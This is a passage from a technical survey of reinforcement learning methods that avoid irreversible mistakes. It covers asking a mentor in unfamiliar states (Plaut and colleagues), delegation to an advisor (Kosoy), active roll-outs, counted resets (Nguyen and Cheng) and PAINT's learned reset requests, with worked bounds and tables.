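where $\mathrm{Regret}(T)$ compares the learner with the best long-run average reward, and $\|V^*_\gamma\|_{\mathrm{sp}}$ is the difference between the largest and smallest values of $V^*_\gamma$. This difference is at most twice the bias span. Setting $\gamma=1-1/T$ therefore reduces the first term to at most $2H$. With a span of 10, ordinary regret can exceed the own-path measure by at most 20, however long the run. This is how they obtain their $\sqrt T$ bound. In Heaven or Hell, the difference is $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the first term would be $T$, which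 is no bound at all.

Own-path regret also suits a system that declines whatever anyone does, such as a machine that wears out at the same rate under every policy. It then makes sense to ask how well the learner uses what is left of the machine. To distinguish this case from a learner that breaks the machine, an evaluator could report the fall in $V^*_\gamma$ alongside the regret and compare it with the fall under the reference policy. The evaluator can compute $V^*_\gamma$ in a simulator, where the model is known. On a single real run, $V^*_\gamma$ is unknown, and a learner that has fallen into a trap may never observe what it could have earned elsewhere.

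## Guarantees that rely on a mentor or on counted resets

A learner that has to choose between Heaven and Hell needs only one piece of advice, given before its first step. Real systems have many such choices, and a learner that asks for advice at every step never works on its own. The question is whether it can gradually stop asking without making a fatal mistake. Another form of help is to reset the learner after a mistake, with the number of resets counted in the theory.

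### Asking in unfamiliar states

In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the learner observes the current state and can ask the mentor before it acts. It gets no resets and never observes rewards. The mentor follows a fixed policy $\pi^m$, good or bad, and the learner knows a class of policies that contains $\pi^m$. The learner's regret relative to the mentor and its number of questions must both grow more slowly than $T$.

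Take a robot on a loading dock 10 metres deep. Its state is its distance from the edge, and it can either continue or turn back. The mentor's answer at 3 metres is useful at 2.8 metres only if advice carries over between similar states. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. Let $\mu_t(s,a)$ be the chance of getting through step $t$ safely after action $a$ in state $s$. For some constant $L$ and all states $s$ and $s'$,

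$$\bigl|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\bigr|\le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

Both terms describe what happens in state $s$, one under the mentor's action for $s$ and the other under the mentor's action for $s'$. If $L$ is 0.1 per metre and the mentor continues at 3 metres, continuing at 2.8 metres is at most 0.02 more dangerous than what the mentor would do there.

The learner runs a default algorithm that predicts the mentor's action. Before acting on a prediction, it looks for the nearest stored state in which the mentor chose that same action. If this state is within a distance $\varepsilon$, the learner takes the predicted action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, copies the answer and stores it. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a stored answer of "continue" at 3 metres lets the robot continue at 2.95 metres without asking, but it would have to ask before continuing at 2.8. A stored answer of "turn back"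 at 2.85 metres would not change this, because the mentor chose a different action there.

The rule allows mistakes but limits the extra risk from each one to $L\varepsilon$, because the robot continues without asking only when the mentor has continued from a state within $\varepsilon$ of the current one.

### From prediction to safety to reward

The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one.

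It starts with an algorithm that sees the mentor's action after every step and makes at most $R(k)$ mistakes on average in $k$ steps. Plaut and colleagues run this algorithm on a random sample of steps, asking with probability $k/T$ each time. The sample contains a share $k/T$ of all mistakes on average, so the expected number of mistakes in the whole run is at most

$$M=\frac{T}{k}R(k).$$

In a run of a million steps with about 32,000 random questions, the factor $T/k$ is about 32. If the algorithm makes 10 mistakes in the sample, the learner makes about 320 in total.

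The familiarity rule then turns a bound on mistakes into a bound on danger. The learner's total extra risk over all steps is at most $L\varepsilon M$. On the dock, with $\varepsilon$ set to a millimetre, this is $0.1\times0.001\times320=0.032$. The number of questions is at most of order

$$k+M+\frac{|A|\,D^n}{\varepsilon^n},$$

for $|A|$ actions, $n$ state dimensions and a largest distance $D$ between visited states. The last term counts the answers needed to cover the space, which is about 20,000 on the dock. The term $M$ is there because the mentor sometimes contradicts the prediction. The stored answer then doesn't make the predicted action familiar, and the learner may have to ask again nearby.

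Going from safety to reward is harder, because regret compares separate runs, and a single wrong turn can keep the two apart forever. Plaut and colleagues split the regret into a loss from being in worse states than the mentor and a loss from taking worse actions in the same states. To see how this works, imagine that the learner and the mentor start together and have the same luck. They stay together as long as they choose the same actions. Here local generalization applies to the transition probabilities, so after a mistake their next states differ with probability at most $L\varepsilon$. The chance that they ever separate is therefore at most $L\varepsilon M$, and separating costs at most $T$ in reward. While they are together, each mistake costs at most 1. Altogether,

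$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\le M+T\,L\varepsilon M.$$

On the dock, this is about 32,000 out of a possible reward of a million, and nearly all of it comes from the small chance of ending up permanently in a worse place.

### The final theorem and its conditions

To balance questions against risk, Plaut and colleagues set $k=T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$. The total extra risk of catastrophe is then at most of order

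$$L\,T^{-1/(2n+2)}\,(d\log T+1/\sigma),$$

which falls to zero as $T$ grows. For multichain MDPs with infinitely many states, their final theorem bounds the regret and the expected number of questions $Q(T)$:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=O\!\left(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}(d\log T+1/\sigma)\right),\qquad Q(T)=O\!\left(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\bigl(d+1/\sigma+\mathbb E[D^n]\bigr)\right).$$

The theorem requires local generalization for the transition probabilities but not for the rewards. The numbers $d$ and $\sigma$ describe how hard the mentor's policy is to learn. In one version, $d$ is the VC dimension of the policy class, the largest number of states on which its policies can produce every combination of actions. Rules of the form "continue if you are more than $\theta$ metres from the edge" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule continues at 2 metres and turns back at 3.

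With a finite VC dimension, the guarantee also requires the next state to be random enough that, whatever has happened so far, no set of states is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under some fixed baseline distribution. If wheel slip spreads the robot's next position evenly over 1 metre of the 10-metre dock, $\sigma$ is 0.1. A robot that moves exactly as commanded fails this condition unless it has only a few possible positions.

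For such a robot, a second version of the theorem drops the $1/\sigma$ terms and takes $d$ to be the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner. This is a stricter condition, since even threshold rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension. An adversary can keep choosing a state in the middle of the interval where the threshold could still lie. Both versions assume two actions, but Plaut and colleagues extend them to more by training a separate predictor for each action.

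Local generalization and a learnable class are both necessary in some form. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues consider a world without local generalization, in which every departure from the mentor's action is fatal. The learner must then avoid every mistake, which is impossible for some classes even when their VC dimension is finite and the states are random.

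They also prove that local generalization alone is not enough. For example, the interval from 0 to 1 can be divided into 10,000 sections, with a coin toss deciding which of two actions is right in each. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and slightly dangerous in the middle, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 if $L=1$. A learner that asks the mentor 1,000 questions must guess in at least 9,000 sections. Over a million random states, it has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving, while the mentor is certain to survive. In general, if the learner asks on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case chance of catastrophe tends to 1.

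### How slowly independence arrives

The exponent $(2n+1)/(2n+2)$ is close to 1 unless the state has very few dimensions. The following figures leave out all constants and logarithms.

| State dimensions | Familiar distance $\varepsilon$ for a million steps | Questions in a million steps | Run length at which the learner asks on 10 percent of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | $10^4$ |
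| 3 | 0.03 | 178,000 | $10^8$ |
| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 | $10^{22}$ |

At a thousand steps per second, $10^{22}$ steps take about 300 billion years. The constants make this worse. In ten dimensions, doubling the range of the states multiplies the factor $D^n$ by 1,024. The safety bound is also weak in high dimensions. For a million steps, the factor $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ is 0.03 in one dimension and 0.53 in ten.

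Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear when $n$ is large. They attribute this to the number of questions needed to cover the space, and suggest giving the learner recorded data to start with. Traps may not be the main reason the bounds are so weak. As they point out, an earlier regret bound for infinite state spaces has the same exponent, even though it assumes every error is recoverable.

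A learner that plans for a longer run has a lower risk of catastrophe because it asks more questions and uses a stricter threshold from the first step. The risk doesn't fall as the run goes on. Plaut and colleagues say that a standard doubling trick removes the need to know the run length $T$. The learner would plan for 1,000 steps, then for 2,000 more, then for 4,000, and so on. This trick can't make the total risk vanish, because any risk taken in the first phase stays in the total. In one dimension, the bounds for successive phases shrink by only 16 percent each time, so they add up to about six times the first one. An operator who doesn't know how long a machine will run can still keep the total risk small by starting with a very long phase, but the learner will then ask more questions.

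### Doing better than the mentor

Plaut and colleagues' learner never observes rewards, so it can't discover that the mentor's action is a poor one. If a cautious mentor always takes a longer route than necessary, the learner will too. The advantage of learning without rewards is that the safety bound holds simultaneously for every kind of danger that satisfies local generalization.

A learner can do better if it knows that its mentor's actions are safe and doesn't assume that they are the best ones. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, studies a learner that can hand over a step to an advisor, who then acts on the real system. The system has finitely many states and actions, and the reward in each state is known. The learner also has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the system works and how the advisor behaves. The advisor must satisfy two conditions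 in every state:

- it never takes an action that reduces the reward attainable in the long run;
- it takes an optimal action with probability greater than some $\epsilon>0$.

The learner uses Thompson sampling, like Adler and Subramanian's learner for queues, and draws a new hypothesis at fixed intervals. It updates its beliefs after each observation and discards hypotheses that have become very unlikely. Before each step, it checks whether the advisor has some chance of taking the planned action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe under all of them and the learner takes it; otherwise it delegates to the advisor.

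Suppose a warehouse has three safe routes and the advisor picks one at random each time. Once the learner is sure that the advisor might use any of them, it may use any of them itself and can settle on the fastest. Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy, with rewards discounted by $\gamma$. The total regret is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$ and the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. For $\gamma=0.999999$, which corresponds to planning about a million steps ahead, these are about 32,000 and 32, ignoring constants.

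The constants matter here too. With ten hypotheses, two actions, an advisor that acts optimally at least a tenth of the time, and recoverable errors that lose about 10 steps' worth of reward, the regret bound gives no guarantee until the learner plans more than about 300 million steps ahead. This calculation sets the theorem's unknown constant to 1. Plaut and colleagues object that tracking beliefs over hypotheses is impractical without strong assumptions, such as a short list of hypotheses.

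Maillard and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, use a helper that has no policy of its own and doesn't need to know which action is right. The learner specifies a policy and asks to see where it would lead. The helper has to try the policy without harming the real system, which amounts to having a simulator. For a large class of multichain MDPs, their "active regret" is of order $\sqrt T$, and the learner needs only about $\log T$ steps of these trial runs. Plaut and colleagues add that both the regret and the number of trial steps can grow in proportion to $T$ in the worst case, because they depend on how bad an irreversible action can be.

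| | Plaut and colleagues | Kosoy | Maillard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Infinitely many | Finitely many | Finitely many |
| Help | Shows its action | Takes the action | Tries out the learner's policy |
| What the helper needs | A policy worth copying | Only safe actions, sometimes an optimal one | A harmless way to try policies |
| Can the learner surpass the helper? | No guarantee | Yes | Yes |
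| Help in a million steps, without constants | 32,000 questions in one dimension | 32 delegations | 14 trial steps |

### Mentors who are wrong or slow

A mentor with a one in a million chance of disaster at each step will probably fail within a million steps. A learner with no regret does just as well as this mentor, so having no regret does not make it safe. Plaut and colleagues reply that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there is no such person, it may be better not to build the system. Even with a poor mentor, their bounds limit how much faster the learner becomes unsafe than the mentor does. Requiring a safe mentor is reasonable for surgery or driving, which people already do, but it rules out tasks that nobody has mastered.

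Kosoy's advisor can perform poorly on average but must never make a fatal mistake. An advisor who drives off the dock even once in a million steps violates this condition. The learner would then treat driving off the dock as safe, because the advisor might do it.

The mentor must also be consistent. Plaut and colleagues assume a fixed policy from a known class, which excludes a supervisor who gives different answers when tired. The answer must also arrive before the learner acts. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres in the two seconds its driver takes to respond. Plaut and colleagues have in mind supervisors who are already present, such as a doctor watching over a surgical system. But at ten seconds per answer, such a supervisor would need about 62 days without a break to answer the 534,000 questions in the ten-dimensional case.

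A more basic difficulty is recognising an unfamiliar state. Plaut and colleagues discuss a spot on an X-ray whose cancer risk jumps once it is larger than 3 millimetres. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres are then close in size but very different in risk, which violates local generalization. They reply that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The learner needs only the distance from the current state to the nearest stored one, not the encoding itself or the value of $L$.

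This reply shifts the problem to measuring distance, and the measure has to agree with an encoding that may be unknown. If the learner's distances are ten times too small, each mistake can do ten times as much harm, and the bound gets worse by the same factor. If its sensors can't distinguish solid floor from thin ice, it will treat the ice as familiar and won't ask the mentor for help, and no bound applies. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar states and that building one is a major open problem.

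### Paying for resets

If someone can reset the learner after a mistake, it may not need advice beforehand. It can make mistakes as long as it needs resets less and less often. Nguyen and Cheng divide a run into $K$ episodes of $H$ steps. Each episode begins where the last one ended, unless the learner has entered a state that requires a reset. The learner doesn't know in advance which states these are.

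These guarantees assume that some policy avoids resets from every state in which an episode begins. Assuming this only for the first state of the run isn't enough, because one of the learner's first actions could lead to a reset that puts it in a state from which every action leads to another reset. A learner with no prior knowledge may well take that action, and it then needs a reset in every later episode.

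For a policy $\pi$ and a starting state $s_k$ in episode $k$, let $V_r^\pi(s_k)$ be the expected reward and $V_c^\pi(s_k)$ the probability of a reset. Nguyen and Cheng look for the highest reward with a reset probability of zero. They put a price $\lambda(s_k)$ on a reset and define the score

$$\mathcal L_k(\pi,\lambda)=V_r^\pi(s_k)-\lambda(s_k)\,V_c^\pi(s_k).$$

This makes learning a game between two algorithms. One chooses the policy to try to raise the score, and the other chooses the penalty to try to lower the score.

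The starting states keep changing and depend on the learner's own behaviour. In most problems with constraints, the best policy depends on the starting state, so the policy player would have no fixed target. Requiring zero resets solves this, because a single policy is then optimal from every starting state that allows the learner to avoid resets. That policy maximises reward using only the actions that keep the probability of a reset as low as possible in each state.

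Nguyen and Cheng prove that the sum of the two players' regrets bounds both the learner's regret and its number of resets. The bound on resets holds because raising the penalty per reset by 1 lowers the total score by exactly the expected number of resets. If there were many resets, either the player who sets the penalty would have done much better with a higher one, or the player who chooses the policy would have done much better with the reset-free policy, so at least one of them would have high regret.

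They then give algorithms for both players in linear MDPs, where rewards, reset costs and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features. With high probability, the regret and the number of resets are each at most of order

$$(B+1)\sqrt{d^3H^4K},$$

up to logarithms, where $B$ bounds the price player's parameters. A hundred times as many episodes therefore allow only ten times as many resets. But with five features and episodes of 20 steps, the bound on resets drops below one per episode only after 20 million episodes, even if we ignore $B$ and the other constants. The count also treats all resets alike, so standing a robot up costs the same as replacing it.

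### Interventions in simulated experiments

A count of resets leaves out the work of watching for when one is needed. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) lets the learner request a reset itself. Its method, PAINT, trains a classifier to predict whether the learner can still return to its starting conditions, and calls a person when the predicted probability falls below one half. The person resets the system and labels some of the states visited since the last reset as reversible or irreversible.

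Every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person can find the first one by binary search. For a stretch of 25,000 steps, this takes about 15 labels instead of 25,000. PAINT also gives actions that lead to irreversible states a lower value than any reversible behaviour could have, so the learner learns to avoid them.

Xie and colleagues tested PAINT in simulation, with five training runs per task.

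| Task | Irreversible event | Interventions | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a mug on a table | Mug leaves the permitted area | 80 | 1,021 |
| Inserting a peg | Peg falls off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Running at a set speed | Robot flips onto its back | About 750 | 8,748 |

On the two manipulation tasks, PAINT trained for 3 million steps and needed up to 15 times fewer interventions than earlier methods. It requested them less often as training progressed. On the running task, it needed about as many resets as a version that received a label at every step indicating whether the robot had flipped over, for a total of 3 million labels.

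A method can also use few interventions and still learn little. MEDAL, which has no rule for requesting help, used only 10 interventions on the manipulation tasks but made no meaningful progress. PAINT learned the manipulation tasks partly from demonstrations, so it had help beyond the resets it requested.

Classifier errors matter in both directions. In a maze with trenches that the learner couldn't leave, the classifier marked everything away from the path to the goal as irreversible, including places from which the learner could have returned. Xie and colleagues consider this useful because it kept the learner on the path, though it would hinder the learner if the goal moved. The opposite error, which they say can happen when irreversible states first appear late in training, delays the call for help. A stuck robot then goes on collecting useless data, or damaging itself, until the classifier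 marks its state as irreversible. Xie and colleagues prove a bound on the reward lost through classifier errors, but with $\gamma=0.99$ and an error of 0.01 in the predicted probabilities, the bound allows a loss of 200 when the largest possible total reward is 100.

PAINT requests help after the learner gets stuck, whereas a mentor gives advice before the learner acts. Help that comes afterward is enough if a robot has dropped a peg, but not if it has driven off a dock and broken beyond repair.
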